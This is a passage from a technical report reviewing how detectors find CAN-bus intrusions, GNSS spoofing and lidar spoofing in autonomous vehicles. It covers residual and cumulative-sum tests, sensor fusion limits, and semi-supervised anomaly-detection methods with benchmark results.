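Ameen and colleagues traced the differences between attacks to two causes. The first is the size of the change. The speedometer and reversing-light attacks use the same identifier, which the car sends 100 times a second, but forcing the speedometer to its maximum changes a whole byte, while the reversing-light attack changes one bit. The second is how often the forged message appears. The car sends the coolant temperature only 10 times a second, and 78% of the shortest windows recorded during the coolant attack were labelled as attacks but contained no forged message for a detector to find.

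Window length may also explain why the coolant attack was the hardest for the neural network but gave the correlation methods their highest average best score. The network's windows lasted about 21 to 178 milliseconds, long enough for at most two coolant messages. The windows in Moriano and colleagues' tests lasted half a second to four seconds, long enough for 5 to 40 messages. A longer window collects more evidence about a message the car rarely sends, but it also delays the alarm. A delay of a few seconds may be acceptable for a false temperature warning but not for a forged brake command.

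## How do detectors recognise spoofed position, lidar and other sensor data?

Detectors recognise spoofed sensor data by checking whether it is physically possible, or whether it agrees with data the attacker has probably not altered, such as the sensor's earlier readings or those of another sensor. These checks catch sudden, large errors easily and need no labelled attacks. A slow drift is harder to catch because each step can be smaller than the sensors' ordinary errors, so the detector has to add up small disagreements over time. If an attacker falsifies every source being compared consistently, the detector will find no disagreement.

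### Checking a satellite position

A detector can flag a position that jumps 300 metres in a second, because a car can't move that fast. It can also compare the receiver's current readings with earlier ones to find other sudden changes, such as a drop in the number of satellites being tracked. Data from another sensor may also conflict with the receiver's, for example when the reported position moves while the wheels are still.

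Receivers can also examine the radio signals themselves. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) reviews several methods. A receiver usually tracks more satellites than it needs, so it can check whether their signals agree, but a consistent set of forged signals will pass this check. It can also look for a surge in signal power, but reflections from buildings make the power fluctuate in cities even without an attack. A vehicle with several antennas can measure the direction of each signal, but this requires special hardware. Europe's Galileo satellites now broadcast authentication data, but most self-driving vehicles have older receivers that can't process it. Much recent research therefore compares the receiver's position with data from the vehicle's other sensors, which requires only software.

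### The receiver and the wheels

The comparison starts with two estimates of how far the vehicle has moved, as Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, set out. If pₜ is the receiver's position at time t, in metres east and north, the displacement it implies is

Δpₜ(receiver) = pₜ − pₜ₋₁

The wheels and a gyroscope provide the other estimate. If v is the wheel speed, ψ the heading and Δt the time between readings, then

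Δpₜ(onboard) = Δt · v · (cos ψ, sin ψ)

The gyroscope measures the yaw rate, which is how fast the car is turning. Adding the yaw rate times Δt to the previous heading gives the new one. The residual is the difference between the two displacements:

rₜ = Δpₜ(receiver) − Δpₜ(onboard)

Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second, heading 30 degrees north of east. After one second, the onboard sensors imply a displacement of (8.66, 5.00) metres. If the receiver implies (8.75, 5.05), the residual is (0.09, 0.05), which is about 0.1 metres long.

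Comparing displacements keeps earlier errors from carrying over into each reading. A position calculated only from wheel speed and heading becomes less accurate throughout a drive, but a one-second displacement contains only the error from that second.

### Adding up small differences

A residual of 0.1 metres means little by itself, but the same residual every second for a minute puts the position 6 metres wrong. The cumulative-sum test is a standard way to detect such a pattern:

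S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + r(t) − k)

Here r(t) is the residual in one direction, such as along the road, and k is an allowance for ordinary error. The sum S starts at zero and never falls below it. The detector raises an alarm when S passes a limit. A second sum with the sign of r reversed detects drift in the opposite direction.

Suppose ordinary error in the residual has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres per one-second step, and an attacker adds a drift of 0.1 metres per step. A detector that judged each step separately, with a limit of 0.6 metres, would flag only about 0.6% of the attacked steps. With k = 0.05 metres, the cumulative sum grows by an average of 0.05 metres per step. If the alarm limit is 1 metre, the alarm comes after about 20 steps, when the position is about 2 metres wrong, which is enough to put a car partly in the next lane.

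A limit of 1 metre would still cause too many false alarms for everyday use. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, noise alone would push the sum over the limit about once every 140 steps, or every two to three minutes. Raising the limit to 2 metres would reduce false alarms to about one every 35 minutes, but the position would be nearly 4 metres off by the time the detector caught the same attack.

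Persistent errors cause more trouble than random noise. If worn tyres make the wheel speed wrong by 1%, a car travelling at 20 metres per second gains an error of 0.2 metres every second, twice the attacker's drift. The sum would reach 1 metre in about seven seconds. Raising k to 0.25 metres would prevent this false alarm, but in a car with accurate wheel speeds, an attacker could then add 0.2 metres of error every second and the sum would still tend to fall back to zero. Only a chance run of noise would set off the alarm. On average this would take over two minutes, and the position would by then be about 28 metres wrong.

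Better motion sensors allow a smaller k. Aldeen and colleagues describe a monitor by Kujur and colleagues that adds up small disagreements between a satellite receiver and inertial sensors, and can detect deviations of a few centimetres in under a minute.

### GPS-IDS: a vehicle model with labelled attacks

Abrar and colleagues built the GPS-IDS detector along with the AV-GPS dataset. GPS-IDS starts from a "bicycle model", a simplified description of a car with one front and one rear wheel, which predicts sideways speed and yaw rate from the steering angle. They added the satellite receiver, path planner and controller to this model because a false position makes the planner calculate that the vehicle is off its route, and the controller then steers to correct the apparent error. This gives 14 variables, including position, number of satellites, distance from the planned path, steering angle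 and yaw rate.

GPS-IDS is a supervised detector, because Abrar and colleagues trained its classifiers on entries labelled normal or attack. The paper's title nevertheless calls it "anomaly-based", and the introduction describes flagging departures from normal behaviour. The physics mainly determined which variables the classifiers received.

A small neural network did best of the seven types of classifier compared on the rover data, with an average F1 of 94.4%. Each was trained on one of the three recordings at a time and tested on all three. A network of the same type averaged 97.1% on the simulated data, although the randomly placed false positions there are easy to recognise.

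Other classifiers did much worse with fewer training examples. A support vector machine trained on either of the two smaller recordings found only about 6% of the attacks in the largest one. The neural network found 86% after training on the medium-sized recording and 69% after training on the smallest.

The test also allowed shortcuts. Latitude and longitude are among the 14 variables, so a classifier could learn to associate certain places with attacks. When training and testing on the same recording, Abrar and colleagues split the entries at random, so neighbouring seconds of one drive could appear in both the training and test data. The rover lost its satellites in the attack they plotted, so the satellite count alone might have identified much of it.

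On the one drive that includes the start of an attack, the GPS-IDS neural network raised the alarm after 10 seconds, and the rover's built-in check took 23. The built-in check uses a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction of the vehicle's state with noisy sensor readings, and it stops the rover when the readings from two sensors stay too uncertain for a second. A car on a motorway would cover about 300 metres in 10 seconds. Abrar and colleagues acknowledge that this is a long delay for a self-driving vehicle, though they note that the attack needs four to seven seconds to take effect.

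### An adaptive threshold learned from clean driving

In *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025), Mohammadi, Ahmari and colleagues used no attack labels in training, which makes their system a normal-only detector by this report's definitions. Their neural network predicts the car's next displacement from ten readings each of speed, heading and the time between samples. They trained it on 120,000 samples of ordinary driving from a Honda test car around San Francisco, and added simulated attacks only for testing.

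The detector compares the predicted displacement with the displacement the receiver reports. A fixed threshold of 1.79 metres, the largest error in the clean data, catches big jumps. To catch smaller jumps, the detector also keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the errors and flags any error more than five standard deviations from the mean. It updates the mean and standard deviation only with errors that pass this test.

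DBSCAN is a clustering algorithm that normally finds dense groups of points. Mohammadi and colleagues keep a single group and drop the minimum number of points, which in effect reduces the algorithm to the five-standard-deviation rule. The starting figures come from 120,000 readings, so each new reading changes them little. This makes it harder for an attacker to shift the baseline, but the threshold may take hours to adjust to a change in the car.

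Mohammadi and colleagues imitated a gradual attack by moving the reported position 1.41 metres in each of 101 steps, about 141 metres in total. Each step was below the fixed threshold, but the adaptive rule flagged them all. They report an accuracy of 98.38%, and the same row of results lists 100% of attacks flagged and 99.18% of normal readings passed. One of the three figures is probably a misprint, because accuracy must lie between the other two.

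The attack was also less gradual than it sounds, since each step was 14 times as large as the drift in the cumulative-sum example. The adaptive rule judges each error separately instead of adding them up, so an attacker whose steps stayed within five standard deviations could continue for a long time without triggering an alarm.

### Learning how a drift builds up

Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection*, built a detector that does add errors up. They first scale the residual by its usual variability:

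eₜ = rₜᵀ Σ⁻¹ rₜ

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of normal residuals, so e is a squared Mahalanobis distance, the measure used earlier to spot an unlikely pair of speed readings. They then accumulate the excess over the normal level:

aₜ = max(0, ρ·aₜ₋₁ + eₜ − μ − κ)

The constant μ is the median of e in normal driving, κ is an extra allowance, and ρ, which is at most 1, lets old evidence fade. With ρ = 1, this is a cumulative-sum test on the squared residual. The detector passes the running total, the current residual and the residual's rate of change to a "liquid" neural network, whose memory changes at a speed that depends on the input.

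Sabir and colleagues used labelled attacks to train the network and choose its alarm threshold, so this detector is supervised, even though the residual can be computed without labels. Without the running total, recall on the main AV-GPS recording fell from 85% to 12%, and F1 from 0.91 to 0.21.

Their companion paper, which sets out the residual, describes another supervised detector. It judges the latest ten readings at a time and keeps no memory of earlier ones. The two detectors failed in different places:

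| AV-GPS recording | Whole-drive detector, F1 | False positive rate | Ten-reading detector, F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of the main recording | 0.914 | 0.3% | 0.954 | 0.9% |
| Different location, with more trees | 0.957 | 1.3% | 0.837 | 12.6% |
| One continuous drive | 0.873 | 12.7% | 0.978 | 3.2% |

The two papers divided the main recording differently, so the first row isn't an exact comparison. In the other two rows, both detectors were tested on recordings not used in their training. At the different location, the ten-reading detector still scored nearly every attack higher than nearly all normal driving, but its threshold was too low for the new conditions. The whole-drive detector missed one of the four attacks there, despite its high F1.

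On the continuous drive, the whole-drive detector, a trained network, took 16 seconds to detect the first attack and 54 to detect the second, with two periods of false alarms. The Kalman-filter check, a simple method that uses no attack labels, took 22 and 29 seconds, which was faster on average, and raised no false alarms. The ten-reading detector was faster still, responding within four readings both times, but it also raised false alarms. Two attacks on one slow rover are too few to rank the methods.

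AV-GPS contains obvious jumps in speed, so it is also doubtful whether it can test subtle spoofing. In Sabir and colleagues' comparison, an ordinary recurrent network detected the attacks in the main recording with an average delay of zero, which would hardly be possible if the attacks began as small drifts.

Sabir and colleagues also rebuilt several of the GPS-IDS classifiers and tested them with each stretch of driving kept entirely in either the training data or the test data. Average F1 fell to between 0.68 and 0.79, and the classifiers wrongly flagged 38% to 68% of normal data. The neural network scored 0.74, compared with an average of 0.944 in the original tests. These figures may understate GPS-IDS's performance, since Sabir and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had to reconstruct the input variables, but they suggest that the random split contributed a good deal to the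 original scores.

The two teams also disagree about how many of the 62,042 entries in the main recording are labelled as attacks. Abrar and colleagues count 15,255, and Sabir and colleagues count 15,755.

### Comparing manoeuvres with a vision-language model

Aldeen and colleagues' detector compares two estimates of the car's manoeuvre instead of measuring distances. The first comes from a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text together. For every four seconds of driving, the model receives up to twelve camera frames and a sentence giving the change in speed, acceleration and yaw rate. It classifies the manoeuvre as straight, stopped, turning left or turning right. A separate program makes the second estimate from the satellite positions and a road map, and a lasting disagreement between the two raises an alarm.

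The detector's training was supervised, using data labelled by manoeuvre, but it was normal-only with respect to attacks because the data contained none. Aldeen and colleagues adapted two existing models using 820 short clips from Tokyo and tested them on their own drives in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, where traffic keeps to the other side of the road. Both models recognised the manoeuvre in 95% of clips, up from 32% and 23% before the extra training.

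These scores measure how well the models recognise manoeuvres in normal driving. The attack tests were much smaller. Aldeen and colleagues edited the satellite positions and kept the false routes on real roads. The models identified all ten turns whose direction had been reversed, and all 20 clips in which a stationary car appeared to move. One model caught 56 of the 60 clips in which a moving car appeared stationary, and the other caught 53.

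A vision-language model may not be necessary for these attacks. To save computing time, a simple rule first compares the receiver's speed with the wheel speed, and triggers the model only if one indicates movement and the other doesn't. That rule exposes a frozen position or a false movement, so the model meant to confirm the rule's result was responsible for the missed clips. For a reversed turn, the gyroscope alone would show the direction of the turn. The camera does help with recognising manoeuvres in general, since accuracy without it fell to 86% for one model and 82% for the other.

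The method isn't designed to catch a slow drift in the false position. If that position moves gradually sideways while the car goes straight, the camera, wheels and receiver all indicate straight travel. Aldeen and colleagues exclude such attacks from their scope and present the method as an addition to checks on signals and distances.

### Shadows and movement in lidar scans

A lidar measures distance by timing how long a laser pulse takes to return. A solid object stops the pulses that hit it, so it casts a "shadow", a region behind it that returns no echoes. If the lidar is at height H, and the top of an object's far edge is at height h and distance d, the shadow on flat ground extends to a distance of

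dH / (H − h)

A solid car casts a "shadow" by blocking the lidar's view of the road behind it. If the lidar is 2 metres above the road and the car is 1.5 metres high with its far edge 10 metres away, the shadow ends 40 metres from the lidar. If the lidar receives echoes from the road between 10 and 40 metres in that direction, the "car" is probably not solid.

This check suits false objects made of only a few points. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks that choose the points so that object-recognition software accepts a sparse cluster as a vehicle. Most of the laser beams would still pass through the cluster and reach the road behind it. But real objects can also fail the check. A wire fence lets many beams through, and a very dark surface may return no echo, leaving a gap that looks like a shadow with no object in front of it.

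Detectors can also check whether an object moves smoothly over time, as real objects do. If a lidar completes ten scans a second, a car approaching at 20 metres per second moves 2 metres between scans. An object that jumped 5 metres closer between scans would be approaching at 50 metres per second, which is unlikely on most roads. An object is also suspicious if it first appears at close range without having approached or come out from behind something.

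Attacks are hard to keep consistent over time. According to Zhang and colleagues, an earlier study of attacks on trajectory prediction found it much harder to sustain an error over six frames than to cause it in one. However, the car's tracking software can hide gaps in an attack. It keeps an object in memory when a few scans miss it, so that a real pedestrian doesn't vanish from the car's plans, but it can also keep a false object when the attack fails for a few scans. A detector should therefore check the raw scans as well as the tracker's output.

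Zhang and colleagues identify another way the software can amplify an attack. Creating a false vehicle right in front of a modern lidar is difficult, but a false vehicle farther away may be enough if it appears to be moving into the car's path. The prediction software then forecasts a collision, and the car may brake hard.

Geometry provides the rules for these checks, and normal scans are enough to set their tolerances, so none of them needs labelled attacks.

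### What newer lidars changed

Early research on lidar spoofing relied on sensors that fired on a predictable schedule. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) compares nine lidars. None of the three from 2016 and 2017 vary their timing randomly, but five of the six from 2019 onwards do.

Firing lidar pulses at random times works against spoofing because a lidar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and the measured time covers the trip out and back, so a false echo that arrives one nanosecond late appears 15 centimetres too far away. If the attacker can't predict when the lidar will fire, the false echoes appear at random distances and form a scattered cloud instead of an object. Some newer lidars also use pulse fingerprinting, which gives each pulse a recognisable pattern so that the sensor can reject echoes without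 it.

Labelled attacks on older lidars may therefore be a poor guide to attacks on newer ones. The new defences are also incomplete, as Zhang and colleagues report that researchers have already attacked lidars that have them. The reflective surfaces that Yahia and colleagues used get past both defences because the echoes come from the lidar's own pulses and have the right timing and pattern. A shadow check may not help, since a mirror does block the beams that hit it. Comparing the lidar data with a camera's view might help if that view isn't misleading in the same way.

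### The untested case for combining sensors

Most advanced self-driving systems use sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors. Its main purpose is to improve accuracy, but it also makes attacks on a single sensor harder. For example, if an attacker removes a pedestrian from the lidar data, the camera may still detect the pedestrian.

It is unclear how much harder sensor fusion makes an attack. Zhang and colleagues catalogued 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, of which researchers had tested only four against a system with sensor fusion. A detector that catches the other 55 may therefore have learned to catch attacks that fusion would have defeated anyway.

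Zhang and colleagues found other gaps between the experiments and real driving. Many studies assume that the attacker knows how the victim's software works internally, and attacks without this knowledge are usually weaker. Some lidar attacks exist only as points edited into a simulated scan, with no evidence that real equipment could produce them. The published attacks may therefore be less dangerous than they look, and detectors remain untested against attacks that would work on the road.

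Sensor fusion does not stop every attack either. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack in which Shen and colleagues spoofed satellite positions when the fused estimate relied heavily on them, producing errors large enough to take a vehicle off the road. Other researchers altered only the lidar data but made it dominate the fused result. Cao and colleagues designed a physical object that both the camera and the lidar failed to detect.

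Sensors that seem independent may also share information. A car moves while its lidar is scanning, which distorts the scan, and some systems use satellite navigation data to correct this. Li and colleagues showed that false satellite data could corrupt the corrected scan and hide objects in it. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the attack is practical, because it requires the victim's lidar data. Even so, in systems that use this correction, agreement between the lidar and the satellite receiver is weaker evidence that neither has been spoofed than it appears.

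Zhang and colleagues' survey excludes end-to-end driving systems, in which one neural network turns sensor data into driving decisions without separate programs for perception and planning. Aldeen and colleagues describe a rapid industry shift towards such systems, citing models from Waymo and Nvidia. If the driving network didn't produce separate lists of the objects detected by the camera and the lidar, a detector that compares those lists would need another source for them.

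### When every source is wrong

A residual measures disagreement, so it can't reveal an error that both sources share. Suppose an attacker adds the same false displacement b to the receiver's reading and to the onboard estimate. The residual becomes

(Δp(receiver) + b) − (Δp(onboard) + b) = Δp(receiver) − Δp(onboard)

This is the same as before the attack, so the cumulative sum doesn't grow, however long the attack lasts. A lower threshold would only cause more false alarms.

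An attacker would need to falsify the wheel speed and heading as well as the satellite position. Masquerade attacks on the CAN bus show that wheel speeds can be forged, although doing so while spoofing the receiver would take much more skill than either attack alone. Sabir and colleagues assume in both papers that the attacker doesn't control the motion sensors, and Aldeen and colleagues assume the same about the camera and the vehicle's other sensors. Their results therefore provide no evidence about coordinated attacks.

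Sensor fusion relies on a similar assumption, which Guesmi and Shafique describe as the expectation that at least one sensor will be reliable under most conditions. But one reliable sensor may not be enough. If two of three sources agree on a false position, a majority vote would reject the correct one. With only two sources, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which source is wrong. For example, wheels spinning on ice can produce the same residual as a spoofed receiver. If the car responded to the wheelspin by ignoring its receiver, it would discard the correct reading.

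Data from outside the vehicle can help reveal spoofing. Zhang and colleagues describe schemes in which vehicles compare their satellite positions, camera images or lidar scans with those of other vehicles. An attacker who controls every sensor in one car would then also have to deceive nearby vehicles. These schemes need reliable communication and a way to decide which other vehicles to trust, and they offer little help on an empty road.

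## What do a few labelled attacks, or artificial ones, add?

A few labelled attacks usually help a detector find more attacks of the same kinds. They help less with new kinds, and can make a detector miss attacks it would have caught if trained only on normal data. Artificial attacks can supply some of the missing examples, but a detector may learn the quirks of the program that generated them. Two vehicle experiments report F1 scores above 0.99, but both used an easy dataset and thousands of labels.

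### Pushing labelled attacks away from the centre

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, found a way to add labelled anomalies to a one-class detector. They started from Deep SVDD, a neural-network relative of the ball that support vector data description draws around normal data. A network φ turns each observation into a point, and training pulls the points towards a fixed centre c. The anomaly score is a point's distance from c. The new method, Deep SAD, keeps this pull for n unlabelled observations and adds a second sum for m labelled ones:

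minimise (1/(n + m)) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + (η/(n + m)) Σⱼ (‖φ(x̃ⱼ) − c‖²)^ỹⱼ

Here xᵢ is an unlabelled observation and x̃ⱼ a labelled one. The label ỹⱼ is +1 for normal data and −1 for an anomaly, and η (eta) sets how much the labelled data counts. The full formula also penalises large network weights.

An exponent of −1 turns the squared distance into its inverse. A labelled attack therefore adds 4 to its sum at a squared distance of 0.25, but only 0.25 at a squared distance of 4. Training pushes the attack outwards, but more weakly as the distance grows. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues also tried subtracting the squared distance, but training diverged because that loss has no lower limit, and the network could keep reducing it by moving attacks farther away.

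Attacks hidden in the unlabelled data weaken the push away from the centre. Suppose the network maps k labelled attacks and p hidden ones of the same kind to a single point at squared distance u from the centre. Apart from a common factor, they add p·u + ηk/u to the loss, which is smallest when u = √(ηk/p). With η = 1 and ten labelled attacks, u is 1 if there are ten hidden attacks but 0.1 if there are 1,000, and 0.1 may be no farther out than normal traffic.

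The main experiments used image datasets with ten classes each. One class was normal and the other nine were anomalies, but the labelled anomalies came from only one of the nine, so eight types were new at test time. Deep SAD did best on the most complex images. An ordinary supervised classifier did poorly on the new types when labels were few, but caught up on the simpler images as the labels covered more types. On small tabular datasets, older kernel methods did slightly better, perhaps because their settings were tuned on part of the test data.

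An earlier paper, *Toward Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2014), reached a similar result on synthetic data. When new anomalies appeared, methods that ignored the labels could beat supervised ones, and one-class methods extended to use labels did best. Deep SAD is still in use, for example in *Multimodal Learning for Arcing Detection in Pantograph-Catenary Systems* (2026), which uses it to detect electrical arcs between trains and their overhead lines. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports better results from a variant with a different loss.

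### Learning the traffic first

Another approach is to train a model to describe traffic from unlabelled recordings and use the labels only in a short final step. *Always be Pre-Training* (2024) does this for computer networks. It first trains an encoder and a decoder together on raw traffic, then trains the encoder further on a small labelled subset. This should work well if the features that describe traffic also separate attacks from normal data. It may fail for an attack that changes a single bit, because an encoder can discard one bit and still describe the traffic accurately.

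Hoang and Kim (2022), in *Detecting In-vehicle Intrusion via Semi-supervised Learning-based Convolutional Adversarial Autoencoders*, combined both steps in a detector for the CAN bus. It takes the identifiers of 29 successive messages, written as a 29-by-29 grid of bits. For each batch of data, training goes through three stages:

1. The encoder compresses the grid into 12 numbers and the decoder rebuilds it. Two of the numbers stand for the class, normal or attack, and ten hold other features.
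2. Two further networks, called discriminators, learn to tell the encoder's output from random samples. The encoder learns to fool them, which pushes the two class numbers towards a clear choice and the other ten towards a bell curve.
3. The encoder trains on the labelled grids to make the right choice of class.

Only the encoder has to run in the car.

Hoang and Kim's detector reached an F1 of 0.9947 on the Car-Hacking dataset with labels on 10% of the training data, and 0.9984 with labels on 40%. A supervised network trained with every label scored 0.9991, so most of the labels added very little. But the 10% still included about 15,400 labelled attack grids, covering all four attack types in the test. When Hoang and Kim cut the training data until about 2,200 labelled attack grids remained, F1 fell to 0.9806.

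They also tested what they call unknown attacks by removing the labels from one attack type at a time, while leaving those attacks in the unlabelled training data. Recall was above 98% for the flood and the two kinds of forged message, and 84% for random messages. This test fairly represents a manufacturer that has recorded an attack without noticing it, but it doesn't show that the detector can catch an attack that first appears after training. The detector also uses only the order of identifiers, which a masquerade barely changes.

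### Letting the detector label its own data

Pseudo-labelling uses a detector's own predictions as extra labels. In the simple version that *Semi-supervised learning for marine anomaly detection on board satellites* (2025) describes, a network trains on the few labelled examples and then classifies the unlabelled ones. It then trains again, treating its most confident predictions as true labels alongside the original ones.

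If an early prediction is wrong, the next round of training reinforces it, an effect known as confirmation bias. A detector that has seen labelled floods but no masquerades may very confidently classify a masquerade as normal, and retraining will make it even more confident. A stricter confidence threshold would not remove this error.

The problem is worse when attacks are rare. If 1% of 100,000 unlabelled windows of traffic are attacks, a first detector with 60% recall and a 1% false positive rate will correctly label 600 attacks but also label 990 normal windows as attacks. This means 62% of its new attack labels are wrong.

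Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, reduced confirmation bias in image classification. They used probabilities instead of firm labels, blended pairs of training examples, and kept a minimum number of genuinely labelled examples in every batch. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) compared training with 2, 5, 10 and 20 labels per class and found that the bias grows as labels become scarcer, which is when developers most need pseudo-labels.

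*Robust Semi-Supervised Temporal Intrusion Detection for Adversarial Cloud Networks* (2026) criticises most existing methods for assuming that unlabelled traffic is harmless and unchanging, and proposes suppressing unreliable samples.

Some vehicle detectors get extra labels from a stronger model. Nguyen and colleagues trained a "teacher" model on half of a CAN dataset and used it to label the rest. In *CANMentor* (2026), a large language model in the cloud classifies samples of a car's traffic, and the small detector in the car later trains on those predictions. On the ROAD and Car-Hacking datasets, this improved in-car detectors that had missed some types of attack because those types were rare in their training data. The small detector can still learn the language model's mistakes.

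### Comparing attacks with everything else

A developer can also train a classifier to separate the labelled attacks from all the unlabelled traffic, treating the unlabelled traffic as normal. This is a form of positive-unlabelled learning. It works even if the unlabelled traffic contains some hidden attacks, because they change the classifier's scores but not the order of those scores. For example, if 1% of the unlabelled traffic consists of attacks, an observation that is 100 times as common in attacks as in normal traffic is still about 50 times as common in attacks as in the unlabelled traffic.

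This works only when labels are plentiful and the labelled attacks are a fair sample of the hidden ones. Neither condition usually holds for vehicles. Some methods are designed for very few labels, such as DevNet, which trains a network to score labelled anomalies far above a typical range. *Universal Semantic Enhancement for Weakly Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) tests such methods with only eight labelled anomalies per dataset, whereas earlier studies commonly used 30. Hidden anomalies make up 2% of the unlabelled data in its tests.

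### Making artificial attacks

*Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) mathematically describes another weakness of classifiers that learn only from known attacks. Such a classifier accepts an observation as normal if h₁/h₂ is above a threshold, where h₁ is the density of normal data and h₂ is the density of known attacks. Both densities are relative to a uniform distribution over all possible values.

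Suppose every labelled attack on a car forged a high engine speed. A very low engine speed might have an h₁ of 0.01, because it is rare in normal driving, and an h₂ of 0.0001, because it is even rarer among the attacks. The ratio h₁/h₂ is 100, so the classifier confidently labels the reading normal, although a detector trained only on normal data would flag it.

Lau and colleagues add artificial anomalies drawn at random from the whole space. If a share s of the attack examples are real and h₋ is their density, then

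h₂ = s·h₋ + (1 − s)

With equal numbers of real and artificial examples, h₂ for the low engine speed rises to about 0.5 and the ratio falls to 0.02, so the classifier now flags that speed at a threshold of 1. The artificial examples also smooth the boundary between normal and attack data, which makes the boundary easier for a neural network to learn. In experiments on five benchmarks, Lau and colleagues found that adding artificial examples could improve detection of both known and unknown anomalies.

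Random values are less useful for CAN payloads because very few of them fall close to normal traffic, where a careful attacker would try to stay.

Han, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *ADBench*, fit a statistical model to normal data and alter it to produce four more specific kinds:

- **Local anomalies** come from the same clusters as normal data but with five times the variance.
- **Global anomalies** are uniform random values over slightly more than the normal range.
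- **Clustered anomalies** form a group of their own, with average values five times the normal ones.
- **Dependency anomalies** keep the usual spread of each signal but break the links between signals.

The last kind is the closest to a masquerade, such as an ordinary road speed paired with an engine speed that doesn't fit it.

Each method of generating artificial attacks leaves its own traces in the data, and a detector may learn to recognise those traces. If a program creates attacks by shuffling engine speeds, the signal will jump from one message to the next. A detector can score perfectly by looking for jumps, then miss an attacker who forges a smooth but false engine speed. Testing it on more output from the same program wouldn't reveal the mistake.

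Edited recordings can mislead a detector in a similar way, because they lack the vehicle's response to the attack. A detector trained on them might learn that the rest of the car behaves normally during an attack, when in fact the car may brake or lose power. Shahriar and colleagues count the inclusion of this response as an advantage of ROAD over SynCAN.

Generators trained on recorded attacks tend to repeat them. *Advancing CAN Network Security through RBM-Based Synthetic Attack Data Generation* (2025) uses a small neural network to produce 10,000 artificial messages for each of the four attacks in the Car-Hacking dataset. In a sample of the forged gear messages it generated, row after row has the identifier 1087. The extra data improved the detectors' scores, but it contained only attack types that were already in the training data, aimed at one car's identifiers.

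Song and Kim trained a detector on normal Car-Hacking traffic and artificial attacks. Hoang and Kim report that its F1 was 0.98 for the flood, 0.93 for forged gear messages, 0.89 for random messages and 0.985 for forged engine speed. The engine-speed score doesn't measure detection of a new attack, because Song and Kim used some real engine-speed attacks as a hint in training.

*Alleviating Attack Data Scarcity* (2025) describes how the truck maker Scania generates its own artificial attacks. One reason to do this in-house is that buying a commercial detector could mean sharing sensitive details of the network with a supplier.

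### Withholding one attack type

In *Semi-Supervised Adversarial Learning Framework for Controller Area Network Bus Intrusion Detection*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test than Hoang and Kim's. They left one of the four Car-Hacking attacks out of the training data entirely, then tested on that attack.

The detector turns 64 successive messages into a small greyscale image, with one column for the identifier and eight for the payload bytes. A discriminator first learns from labelled images, which make up 5% of the dataset. It then trains on another 25%, along with artificial images that it learns to classify as attacks. A generator produces the artificial images and learns to make the discriminator mistake them for normal traffic, so they should end up closer to normal data than random values would.

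Kim and colleagues also retrained Hoang and Kim's detector under the same rules. The table gives F1 for each withheld attack.

| Attack withheld from training | Kim and colleagues | Hoang and Kim's detector |
|---|---|---|
| Flood | 99.42% | 99.56% |
| Random messages | 99.69% | 78.70% |
| Forged gear messages | 99.64% | 99.35% |
| Forged engine speed | 99.75% | 98.97% |

Hoang and Kim's detector had a recall of 65% on random messages, compared with 84% in the original test, where the training data included unlabelled examples of the attack. The set-ups differ in other ways too, but the drop suggests that the unlabelled examples had helped.

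The new detector uses more labels than the 5% that Kim and colleagues emphasise. In the second stage, the loss pushes normal images towards 0 and known attacks towards 1, so someone must already have labelled that data as normal or attack. By this report's definitions, the training is supervised on 30% of the dataset, with artificial attacks added. None of the published comparisons leaves out the artificial images, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

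The withheld attacks also resembled the known ones, since all four types add extra messages to the bus, and forged gear and engine-speed messages are closely related. The withheld attacks also influenced the design, because Kim and colleagues used them to compare window lengths. With 16 messages per image, the detector found only 32% of the withheld flood. They chose 64, which gave the best results. A developer couldn't choose a window length this way for a truly unknown attack.

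Even a crude rule can catch all four attacks, so the result is weak evidence about masquerade attacks or other cars. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one car and one dataset.

### What general benchmarks show

Comparisons across many kinds of data show more clearly how much labels help. In 2022, Han and colleagues tested 30 methods on 57 datasets, from medical records to network intrusions. With labels on 1% of the anomalies, most semi-supervised methods beat the best method that used no labels. Their median AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.61 for supervised methods. Most supervised methods needed labels on 10% of the anomalies to beat the best method without labels. The labelled and test anomalies came from the same pool, so this comparison measures performance on familiar types.

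The advantage of labels depended on the kind of anomaly. When Han and colleagues created artificial anomalies of a single kind, most methods with labels did worse than the best label-free method on local, global and dependency anomalies. They did better only on clustered anomalies, where a few examples represent the whole group. Floods of near-identical messages resemble clustered anomalies, while masquerades can differ greatly from one another. Choosing the best label-free method still requires knowing what kind of anomaly to expect.

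*Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (Yao, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark by several of the same researchers, compared 36 methods in over 700,000 experiments. The table shows its results on tabular data, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. CatBoost and XGBoost are general-purpose classifiers that combine many decision trees.

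| Method | 1% of anomalies labelled | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DevNet | 0.555 | 0.666 | 0.713 | 0.722 |
| Deep SAD | 0.379 | 0.568 | 0.752 | 0.813 |
| CatBoost | 0.521 | 0.715 | 0.842 | 0.883 |
| XGBoost | 0.241 | 0.622 | 0.795 | 0.858 |

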